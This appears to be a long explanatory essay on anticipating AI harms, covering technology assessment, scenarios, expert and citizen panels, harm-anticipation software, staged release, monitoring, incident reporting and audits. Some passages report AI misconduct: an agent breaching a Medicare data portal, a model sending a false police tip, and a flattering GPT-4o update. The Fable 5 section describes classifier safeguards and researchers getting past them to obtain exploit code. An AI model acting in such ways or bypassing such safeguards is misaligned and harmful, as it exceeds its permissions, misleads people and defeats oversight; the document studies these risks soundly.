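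A warning can inspire the harm it describes. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, said he had arranged them to alert people to the dangers of AI. He said this after investigators had found him, so the explanation may have been self-serving, but if it was true, the calls were partly a result of the warnings they seemed to confirm.

Successful warnings are hard to recognise. Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting consultancy, writes that the best forecasts often never come true because decision-makers act to prevent what was predicted. This can happen, but forecasters who were wrong can also use it as an excuse. Grunwald explains that the excuse is hard to refute because nobody can observe what would have followed from the alternative that people did not choose.

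If a predicted harm does not happen, that is some evidence against the warning, but much less if people took precautions. Suppose a regulator thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or baseless. The harm has a 60% chance of happening if the warning is sound and a 5% chance if it is baseless. If nobody acts and the harm does not happen, the regulator should lower the probability that the warning was sound from 50% to 30%. If precautions had cut both chances of harm by four-fifths, to 12% and 1%, the regulator should lower it only to 47%.

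People did take precautions in 2024. Within weeks of the New Hampshire calls, the American communications regulator confirmed that the law on robocalls covered AI-made voices. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the presidential election. But many of these requests were probably jokes, and people who wanted a fake could use Grok, which made pictures of candidates quite freely. Together with Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates, this suggests that deceptive fakes were rare more because few people saw much advantage in making them than because of the precautions.

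Grunwald wants assessors to judge forecasts by their reasons, because someone who has to decide now cannot wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Other people can examine and criticise a reasoned forecast, whereas they can only believe or disbelieve a fortune-teller, even one who happens to be right. This is good advice for a public decision, although Wise's finding about expertise suggests that a knowledgeable forecaster with good reasons can easily be wrong.

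Assessors can make the reasons behind a forecast easier to check by stating each step separately and saying what they expect if nobody acts. The forecast about election deepfakes had at least three steps: convincing fakes would become cheap, political groups would use them, and enough voters would believe them to change a result. The first had happened by 2024 and the second by 2026, but nobody has yet shown that the third has happened in any national election.

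## Scenarios, expert panels and public participation before release

When nobody can tell which forecast will come true, a provider can still look for decisions that would work reasonably well in several possible futures. Technology assessment has gradually moved towards this more modest aim. The field began in the United States, where Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972 and created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies and the options for dealing with them.

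The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 after political disputes, but by then several European parliaments had similar offices, including the German one that Grunwald later headed. Their network, founded in 1990, had 14 full members and 11 associate members in 2025. *Governing AI Through Assessment* (Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, 2025) explains that early assessors borrowed from risk assessment and tried to predict a technology's consequences without allowing for changes in society. Assessors have since become less confident about prediction. Many now compare several possible futures, or study what people's hopes and fears about a technology reveal about their values.

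Grunwald describes technology assessment in terms of anticipation, inclusion and complexity. Anticipation means considering future consequences to make better decisions now. Inclusion means drawing on the knowledge and values of everyone concerned, and complexity means deciding which of a technology's many connections with society are relevant enough to study. For the symptom chatbot, an assessor might have to imagine how people will use it in three years, talk to patients and nurses as well as programmers, and decide whether to study its effect on emergency department queues.

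Grunwald distinguishes technology assessment from risk analysis by how early it can begin. A risk analyst needs a list of possible harms and some data on how often they happen. Technology assessors can start without either, because part of their work is to find out what the risks might be. They would look for contexts of use missing from the calculation of expected harm before anyone estimated the numbers.

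### Four methods

Scenario building starts with a description of the system and a question, such as how the symptom chatbot will affect patients over the next three years. The team lists the factors that could influence the answer and separates the fairly predictable ones, such as an ageing population, from the uncertain ones, such as whether a phone maker installs the chatbot. It picks the two or three uncertain factors that matter most, combines different outcomes for them, and writes a story about each plausible combination. The team then checks its plans against these stories.

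The main weakness of scenarios is that a good story can seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story less likely, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, which can't be right, because the break happens in every future where both events happen.

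Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert judgements. The organisers send a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier for junior experts to contradict senior ones. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organisers report the middle estimate, the remaining disagreement and the main arguments.

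Suppose nine experts estimate what share of users will follow the symptom chatbot's advice without asking anyone else. Their first answers range from 10% to 80%. A family doctor then points out that many people will use the chatbot because they can't get an appointment, so they will have nobody else to ask. In the second round, the answers range from 40% to 80%. The doctor's reason is better evidence for the provider than the narrower range, because some experts may have changed their estimates only to be closer to the others.

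Citizen panels give people without special expertise time to study a technology. The Danish Board of Technology made one form well known from the late 1980s. The organisers recruit perhaps 15 people of different ages and backgrounds and introduce them to the subject. The members choose their own questions, hear from experts who disagree with one another, and write recommendations. For example, they might consider whether it is acceptable for a clinic to require patients to consult the symptom chatbot before booking an appointment, a question that an error rate can't settle.

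The organisers of a citizen panel can influence its conclusions through how they introduce the topic and which experts they choose, and usually nobody has to follow the recommendations. A small panel can also miss whole groups of people. A panel of 15 people picked at random has a 46% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Organisers therefore have to recruit some groups deliberately, which requires knowing whom the system is likely to affect.

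Constructive technology assessment is one response to Collingridge's dilemma. It brings users and affected groups into the design of a product while its developers can still change it easily. The developers start with a rough design and work out whom it affects. They then discuss a prototype with these people, revise it and repeat the process, so the result is a changed product rather than a report. For example, parents might tell the symptom chatbot's designers that they would use it for a feverish baby, and the designers could then make it ask for the patient's age.

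Public participation works only if developers are willing to change the design. If they invite people after making the important decisions, the discussion can do little more than explain those decisions. Masai and colleagues warn that involving the public so late may even make a controversy worse.

### Two futures for the symptom chatbot

Uptake and reliance are natural uncertain factors to choose for the symptom chatbot, because both can greatly change how much harm it does. In one scenario, it remains a niche product with 50,000 users who want a second opinion. They usually check with a pharmacist or doctor and follow only 20% of the chatbot's advice.

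In the other future, a phone maker installs the chatbot on every handset while waiting times for doctors get longer. Five million people use it instead of seeing a doctor, and they follow 90% of its advice. They also ask about things nobody tested, such as medicine doses for small children, so the share of wrong advice rises from 1% to 3%.

In both futures, each user has ten consultations a year. As in the earlier example about trust, wrong advice harms one in ten of the people who follow it, four in every 1,000 consultations produce a correct urgent warning, and half of the people who ignore such a warning come to harm. Without the chatbot, everyone who needed the warning would have stayed at home.

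| | A second opinion | Instead of a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations per year | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Wrong advice | 1% | 3% |
| Advice that users follow | 20% | 90% |
| Harms from following wrong advice | 100 | 135,000 |
| Harms from ignoring urgent warnings | 800 | 10,000 |
| Total harms with the chatbot | 900 | 145,000 |
| Total harms without it | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If people use the chatbot as a second opinion, most of the harm happens because they ignore good advice. The provider could give every urgent warning a button that calls a nurse. If this led half of the people who would otherwise ignore the warning to heed it, it would prevent 400 of the 900 harms.

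If people use the chatbot instead of a doctor, the same button would prevent only 5,000 of 145,000 harms, because most of the harm comes from wrong advice. The decision about release then matters more than the button. The provider could turn down the phone maker until it has tested the new kinds of question, or have the chatbot refuse questions about small children in the meantime.

A provider that had imagined only cautious users might instead make all the chatbot's answers sound more confident. If users in the first future then followed 50% of the advice instead of 20%, harms would fall from 900 to 750. But if users in the second future followed 95% instead of 90%, harms would rise from 145,000 to 147,500. The nurse button is useful in both futures, so the provider can add it without knowing which one to expect, as long as there are enough nurses to answer.

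These numbers are invented and are not evidence that either future is more likely. A real provider would also have to consider mixed cases, such as a popular chatbot with cautious users. The two scenarios show that whether a design choice is good or bad can depend on uptake and reliance, but they are too few to establish that a choice is safe.

### Stories by users and other non-experts

Researchers have tried some of these methods on AI. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) describes scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning, in which many people write the scenarios. Participants first read about a technology's abilities and limits. Each then writes a short story about its future effects, and may explain the values behind the story or suggest ways to prevent harm. The researchers sort the effects in the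 stories into themes and count them.

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected 156 stories from people in the European Union about how generative AI could harm the news five years later. Participants in a trial run had found it hard to imagine characters with unfamiliar jobs, so the researchers asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers each to write about someone in their own role. They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that appeared to be AI-written or rushed, which left 119.

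All three groups described job losses and inaccurate news. Only the consumers raised copyright problems, and only the developers described a loss of control. These differences are a good reason to ask several groups, though some may be due to chance, since there were only about 40 stories per group.

*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) is the closest study to the symptom chatbot. It analysed stories about personal chatbots by 106 people in the United States. Nine stories involved medical uses, including diagnosis, diet advice and mental health support. Across all the stories, 44% described benefits to individuals and 38% described harms to them, such as overreliance, isolation and loss of skills. Only 5% described benefits to society, while 25% described harms to it.

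About half of the stories were set in everyday private life and a fifth in business. ChatGPT's users later moved towards private uses, but this is weak evidence that the writers foresaw the shift, because the instructions asked about *personal* chatbots. Kieslich and colleagues warn that instructions can bias the stories. People had also been using ChatGPT for about a year when the stories were written, so some writers could describe what they or their friends were already doing.

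The number of stories limits how many unusual harms a study can find. If one person in 100 would think of a particular harm, 106 stories have about a 66% chance of including it. The researchers would need about 300 stories to raise the chance to 95%. If only one person in 1,000 would think of it, 106 stories would probably miss it.

### Software for anticipating harms

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built *AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI), software that suggests to developers how a planned system could cause harm. The user describes the system and chooses some ways it could fail, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant. A language model lists the people and organisations that the system could affect. For each combination of affected party and failure, the software writes the beginning of a short story, which crowd workers and a language model complete with possible harms.

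Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five planned systems, one of them for diagnosing diseases. They collected 4,113 descriptions of harm from 98 crowd workers and the language model GPT-3. The workers' descriptions covered different types of harm from GPT-3's, so combining them gave a more varied list than either source alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI found harms on the lists that they thought they would have missed.

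They also noted that someone has to read the lists, which contained over 800 descriptions per system on average. Reviewing that many at one minute each would take almost 14 hours. *AHA!* also starts from the use its user describes, so an assessor who has not thought of children's medicine doses may get a long list of harms from a different use.

*Farsight*, by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), is designed to identify new uses as well as harms. While a developer writes instructions for an application based on a language model, *Farsight* displays, in the same program, news reports about similar applications that went wrong and AI-generated suggestions of other uses, affected groups and harms. A developer writing instructions for an English-to-French translator might see a suggestion that people could use it for legal or medical documents.

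The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote such instructions. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them, but none of the other six did. In a later study with 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms by themselves after using *Farsight*. They also paid more attention to the people who would use the application and to less immediate harms. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because the study tested what people could do without the software.

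In *ECHO* (December 2025), Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali studied which harms people associate with different kinds of bias in AI systems. They wrote 40 short stories about biased systems for diagnosing diseases and hiring staff. In some, the training data left out part of the population. Each of 251 students read two stories and chose up to two harms per story from a fixed list. ChatGPT also gave answers.

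For patients, worse health and well-being was at or near the top for every kind of bias, as would be expected for a system that diagnoses diseases. The researchers had hoped to find which bias leads to which harm. They tested eight combinations of system and affected group, and the answers differed significantly between biases, at the usual 5% level, only in the one about groups of patients. With about 16 answers per story, the study could easily have missed real differences. Because the list of harms was fixed, the students also could not name any that the researchers had left out.

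*RiskLens*, by Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), searches past incidents for cases that might be relevant to a new product. Its database contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. For a digital wallet, it recommended a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account information. A search based only on similar wording recommended a dispute about an image generator's training data.

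The language model GPT-4o judged *RiskLens*'s recommendations more relevant than those of the simpler search in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores that *RiskLens* learned from, so the test partly measured how well the software had learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers made the same choice as GPT-4o in 86% of 50 comparisons, which provides some independent support.

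The researchers also tested *RiskLens* on products from the 20 months after its training data ended, and GPT-4o preferred its recommendations about as often as before. This shows the method still worked on newer products, but not that it predicted what would go wrong with them. In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience rated their own risk assessment plans more highly after using *RiskLens*. The study had no control group, so they might have given the same ratings after working on their plans for another hour without it.

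| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kieslich and colleagues, news | 119 story writers | Harms in the stories |
| Kieslich and colleagues, chatbots | 106 story writers | Benefits and harms in the stories |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 98 crowd workers, 9 professionals | Number and variety of harms, professionals' opinions |
| Wang and colleagues | 42 users in the main study | Harms that users could identify, opinions of the software |
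| Tantalaki and colleagues | 251 students | Harms chosen from a list |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 users | GPT-4o's preferences, users' opinions of their plans |

None of these studies compared the harms people listed with harms the same systems later caused. In several, this was impossible because the systems were hypothetical.

### Imagined harms and actual harms

Critics can therefore dismiss these predictions as speculation, and some of them are. Longer lists make the problem worse. A list of 800 harms will almost certainly include a few that later happen, just as someone who predicts rain every day will be right whenever it rains. To judge such a list, a researcher would have to count the predictions that failed as well as those that came true.

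The number of people who mention a harm is also a poor measure of its probability, because people tend to mention what they have recently read about or experienced. If 40 story writers describe job losses and one describes an overdose, the provider of a symptom chatbot should still look into the overdose first.

Kieslich and colleagues go too far when they say that writing stories can identify "unknown unknowns". If someone can write a story about a harm, at least one person can already imagine it. But the provider can learn from the stories what other people already know. A carer may know that several residents of a nursing home share one phone, so the chatbot could mix up their medical histories. The provider would then know about a harm it had been unaware of, though it would still be uncertain whether the harm would occur. But asking more people would probably not have revealed the damage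 to the ozone layer, because at first nobody knew that the chemicals could cause it.

Providers can also use a speculative list without believing most of it. If checking an item takes an hour and could prevent a serious injury, it may be worth doing even if the item is probably a false alarm. The argument is much weaker when acting on an item means giving up something valuable, and a frightening story isn't enough reason to abandon a useful medical product.

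### Whose voices count

Kieslich and colleagues want ordinary users to take part because experts can miss harms outside their own experience, and companies may focus on the risks that are least inconvenient for their business. But researchers who invite the public can also leave some groups underrepresented. In the study about news, 106 of the 119 writers were white and 84 had a university degree. The researchers recruited them through an online panel and invited only people who said they spoke fluent English.

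Who takes part can change the result. In the chatbot study, 59% of white participants and 44% of the others described undesirable effects. The sample was too small to explain the difference, but a provider that asked only the white participants would have heard about undesirable effects more often than one that asked only the others.

Most of the students in *ECHO* had technical backgrounds and had to imagine being a hospital or a rejected job applicant. Tantalaki and colleagues accept that this can't replace asking people in those positions. A language model is an even weaker substitute because it has no experience of situations such as waiting for a diagnosis. Its suggestions may still remind a developer to speak to people with that experience.

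People who don't use a system are especially easy to overlook. A survey of a chatbot's users would miss a heart patient who waits longer because the chatbot has sent thousands of others to the emergency department. Affected people may also have no right to take part in an assessment. European law, for example, does not require deployers to consult them for a fundamental rights impact assessment.

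Adding participants does not necessarily make an estimate more accurate. Patients may know better than engineers why they would ignore a warning, but they have no special knowledge of how often the model gets a dose wrong. The provider and the regulator need patients' views most when judging which uses are plausible and which risks are acceptable.

### Cost and speed

These methods vary greatly in the time and money they require. In the chatbot study, participants took an average of 45 minutes and received $9.75 each. Paying all 135 recruits would have cost about $1,300 before bonuses and fees. Reading and sorting the stories probably cost more than collecting them. *Anticipating sociotechnical and ethical challenges of future digital mental health technologies*, by Aicardi, Oram and colleagues, describes a three-year project that produced two short science fiction stories and a series of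 follow-up activities.

A three-year process may be reasonable for thinking about a technology that does not exist yet, but it is too slow for deciding whether to release next month's version of a chatbot. A provider could instead hold a thorough citizen panel on medical chatbots every few years and run a short scenario exercise for each important change. Several providers could share the panel's results, because questions such as whether patients may insist on seeing a human do not depend on any one company's model.

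Software mainly speeds up the listing of possible harms, which was already the easy part. A language model can list 800 in minutes, but someone still has to find out which of them are plausible, and that may require a test, a call to a hospital or a conversation with patients.

### Influence on developers

Even a good list of harms is useless if nobody acts on it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reviews tools that help developers anticipate harms and suggests that they may work better for developers who already care about responsible AI ("RAI"). Among the ten Google employees in the *Farsight* study, those without expertise in responsible AI had the most to learn from such a tool but did not usually think about harms. Building the tool into the program they already use is a sensible response, though people can learn to ignore a warning symbol.

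Much of the other evidence is opinion. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms* (2026) reports that designers found a set of cards about values and harms clear and valuable, based on a survey of 30 designers and interviews with 12. Designers can value such a tool and still build what they had already planned.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had students fill in existing assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot that was either general-purpose or meant for interviewing job applicants. The exercise changed how some students saw the risks, but they had doubts about how well it would help people foresee or reduce harm.

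A developer may also have a commercial reason not to act on a warning, since a nurse button costs money and a rival without one can offer a cheaper chatbot. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, impact assessments need an outside body with the power to make developers change their systems. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) gives scientists, policymakers and legislators a guidebook for using such stories in risk assessments. The guidebook makes the method easier to use, but a company under pressure to release a product can still ignore the results.

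Researchers could test these methods much better than they have so far. Before a chatbot's release, two teams could separately list the harms they expect from it, with only one team first holding a citizen panel or a story-writing exercise. An outside body would keep both lists and, a year later, count how many of the serious harms that had occurred were on each list and how many entries had been false alarms. It would also have to record which entries had led the provider to change the chatbot, because a prevented harm would otherwise look like a false alarm.

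## Staged release, field trials and monitoring

A list of expected harms is also useful after release, because the provider can use it to decide what to monitor. Observing a system in use is the main alternative to predicting its harms. The provider gives a few people access, monitors the results, and expands access if they are good. If they are bad, it changes or withdraws the system. The provider doesn't have to know in advance how many people will use the system or how much they will trust it, as long as it notices problems early enough to act.

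### New technology as an experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is a mixed case, because engineers have run power stations for over fifty years but have barely begun to store waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

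Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one, because it will probably have effects that nobody foresaw. Van de Poel proposes running the experiment deliberately, in small steps and with monitoring, as a way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Most other approaches try to improve foresight, but he thinks foresight will always miss things and can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume the planet.

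Van de Poel adapted three sets of rules for medical experiments on people, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, into sixteen conditions for new technologies.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
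| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; keep harm reversible or compensate for it |

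Van de Poel asks only for some reason to expect benefits. He does not require the expected benefits to exceed the expected risks, because the numbers needed for that comparison are missing. This is consistent, but almost any product would meet this condition, so the other conditions, above all monitoring and the ability to stop, have to provide the protection. He also says that the conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them.

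Other philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. According to *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, Hansson wants to distinguish experiments from mere observation, and Kroes argues that scientific control loses its usual meaning in society. If a provider releases a chatbot to everyone and loneliness then rises, nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused it, because there is no similar group without the chatbot for comparison.

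A field trial can compare outcomes with and without an AI system. A hospital might first run a sepsis model silently, calculating scores without showing them to staff. This measures the model's error rate on the hospital's own patients without affecting their care, but not how nurses respond to alerts. The hospital could then turn on alerts in a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare patient outcomes between the two halves.

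### Regular inspection

Grunwald told acatech that AI systems need approval and then regular checks by "some kind of TÜV". The TÜVs are German organisations best known for inspecting vehicles. A new private car has its first inspection after three years and then one every two years.

Periodic inspection suits a system with one job better than it suits a chatbot. An inspector could test the skin clinic's mole sorter on the clinic's latest biopsies and discover that a new camera had made it less accurate. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that an inspector who came every two years would see only about one version in ten. OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025 and withdrew it within a week.

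Unlike a car inspector, who can ignore the driver, a chatbot inspector would have to examine both the chatbot and what people have been asking it. Someone has to collect that evidence between inspections.

### GPT-2

Staged release means giving access in steps, with a review each time before access is widened. The provider has to decide what to limit, what to measure, and what results it needs before the next step.

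OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February and one with 355 million in May. Versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion followed, and the process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

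During the pauses, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse and studied possible harms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, gives "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. It also mentions beneficial uses and what OpenAI had learned from its partners.

The lack of misuse of GPT-2's smaller versions was weak evidence about how people would use the largest one. Spammers may have ignored the smaller versions because the text was too poor, and a better model could have changed that. OpenAI also could not control the timetable alone. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves.

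### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Such a model helps attackers as much as defenders, so Anthropic let defenders use it first.

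| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces that about 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview to secure important software |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations, once they meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to existing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users |
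| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, after Mythos 5 has returned for some American organisations |

The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This was good evidence that the model was useful and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic would release the model generally only if it could reliably block the most dangerous uses. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the safeguards robust enough. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reported that this was the first wide release of a model in a class that Anthropic had initially considered too dangerous for the public.

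The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months and may have finished that week, or the first statement may already have been out of date. Others cannot easily rely on a condition that the provider both sets and judges.

The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If someone asks Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack, the classifiers pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards in general. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

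Three days after the release, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

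In the nine weeks before the general release, partners mostly tested what the model could do for defenders. This showed much less about whether the safeguards would stop an unknown user, because the partners had good reasons to make the kind of request the safeguards block.

Nobody had agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the bypass added little danger, and users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days with little gain in safety. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A staged release needs such rules for withdrawing a model as well as for widening access to it.

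### What a small first group cannot reveal

Suppose the provider of the symptom chatbot starts with 1,000 users for three months, who have 2,500 consultations. At its original estimate of 500 harms per million consultations, it should expect one or two harms. If the true rate is twice as high, the expected number is two or three, but there is still a 54% chance of no more than two. Even if the provider detects every harm, the trial can't reliably distinguish the two rates.

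The same trial would be better at revealing new uses. If one user in 100 asks four times a year about medicine doses for small children, the provider will see about ten such questions in three months. At the rates in the earlier example, it has only a 14% chance of seeing a child come to harm. A provider that looks only for harms would probably miss the problem, but one that reads users' questions could test the system's answers about children's doses before giving more people access.

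The first users also differ from later ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that the trial covers more kinds of use. The board could also reassure testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. For the symptom chatbot, the board could recruit parents and people who can't get a doctor's appointment. Criminals would be harder to recruit. Even a well-chosen small group can't reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as the crowded emergency departments.

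### The record in medicine

Drug companies run trials with comparison groups before they may sell a drug, and regulators check the results. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), a safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or a safety announcement. Most of the main trials behind such approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

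Although a third of new drugs had a safety event after approval, only three were withdrawn for safety reasons, and doctors could keep prescribing the others with better information. Still, careful trials often miss serious risks. Three quarters of the affected drugs had their first safety event more than 2.5 years after approval, and half had it after more than 4.2 years. GPT-4o, by comparison, spent only 21 months in ChatGPT. A popular chatbot gains users much faster than a drug, which should reveal rare harms sooner, but a harm that takes years to develop might appear only after the version that caused it has been retired.

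AI medical devices have a shorter record than drugs. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. The 6% figure does not show that AI devices are safer than drugs, because many of the devices were new and a recall is a different kind of event from a boxed warning.

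*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied 266 reports to the FDA of safety problems with devices that use machine learning. In 93% of them the problem was with the device, and in the other 7% it was with how people used it. Problems with use were about four times as likely to harm someone. People may be more likely to report a mistake in use when it has hurt a patient, which could explain part of the difference. Still, monitoring that recorded only technical faults would have missed some of the most harmful cases.

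### Usage data and incident reports

The provider has the most direct view of a system in use. It can count what people ask about, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic now keeps business customers' traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it will not train models on the data and will delete it afterwards in almost all cases.

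Thirty days is a reasonable compromise for catching attackers, but it would be too short to follow someone who uses a chatbot for companionship and becomes dependent on it over a year. Usage data also stop when the conversation ends, so the provider of the symptom chatbot can see that it recommended a dose but not whether the child took it.

Incident reports can help researchers learn what can go wrong after an AI system is released. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD's monitor has collected over 17,000 incidents and hazards from the news, and that the AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports from the news and other sources. These collections can't be used to calculate the probability of harm, because they don't record how often people used the same systems without trouble, and they may miss incidents that no journalist hears about.

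Providers can be late to report incidents. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026; *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, The Business Times, October 2026). The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

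An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Neither case seems to have done much direct damage, but the same delays could do much more damage with a more harmful fault. If a fault harms ten people a day, stopping it after four days limits the harm to 40 people, while stopping it after two months allows 600. Better monitoring software can help a provider notice a fault sooner, but it doesn't make the provider tell the people affected any sooner, which is why European law requires some providers to report serious incidents.

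### Audits

An audit is a planned examination of a system against a stated requirement. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that auditors have very different levels of access. A company's own staff know the system best and can inspect the model and its training data, but they are the least independent. An independent firm may get partial access, and outside researchers can often only send inputs and study the outputs.

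Auditors can also disagree about the same data. ProPublica, an American news organisation, investigated COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

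Software that predicts who will reoffend can be right equally often when it flags people in two groups, yet wrongly flag a larger share of the people in one group who do not reoffend. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. The software flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 40%, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%. More data would not settle a dispute over whether the software is fair, so whoever orders the audit has to decide first which kind of error matters.

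### Reddit posts as a warning

People outside the company can also learn from what users say in public. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their software identified topics in the posts without a preset list of harms.

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

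Dai and colleagues then worked out when a monitor could have raised an alert. It would compare a topic's share of new posts with its earlier share, and raise an alert if the share had clearly grown by more than 5%. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day eventually produces a false alarm by chance, so they used a test that limits the chance of ever getting one to 10%, however long it runs. The first alert about therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the flattering GPT-4o update brought the subject wide attention.

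Nobody received that alert, because the researchers calculated it afterwards. They also chose to track therapy when they already knew it would matter. A monitor could have raised an alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT at about the same time, and few people would have thought it important. The software's first set of topics, learned from the 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, would have produced no alert about therapy.

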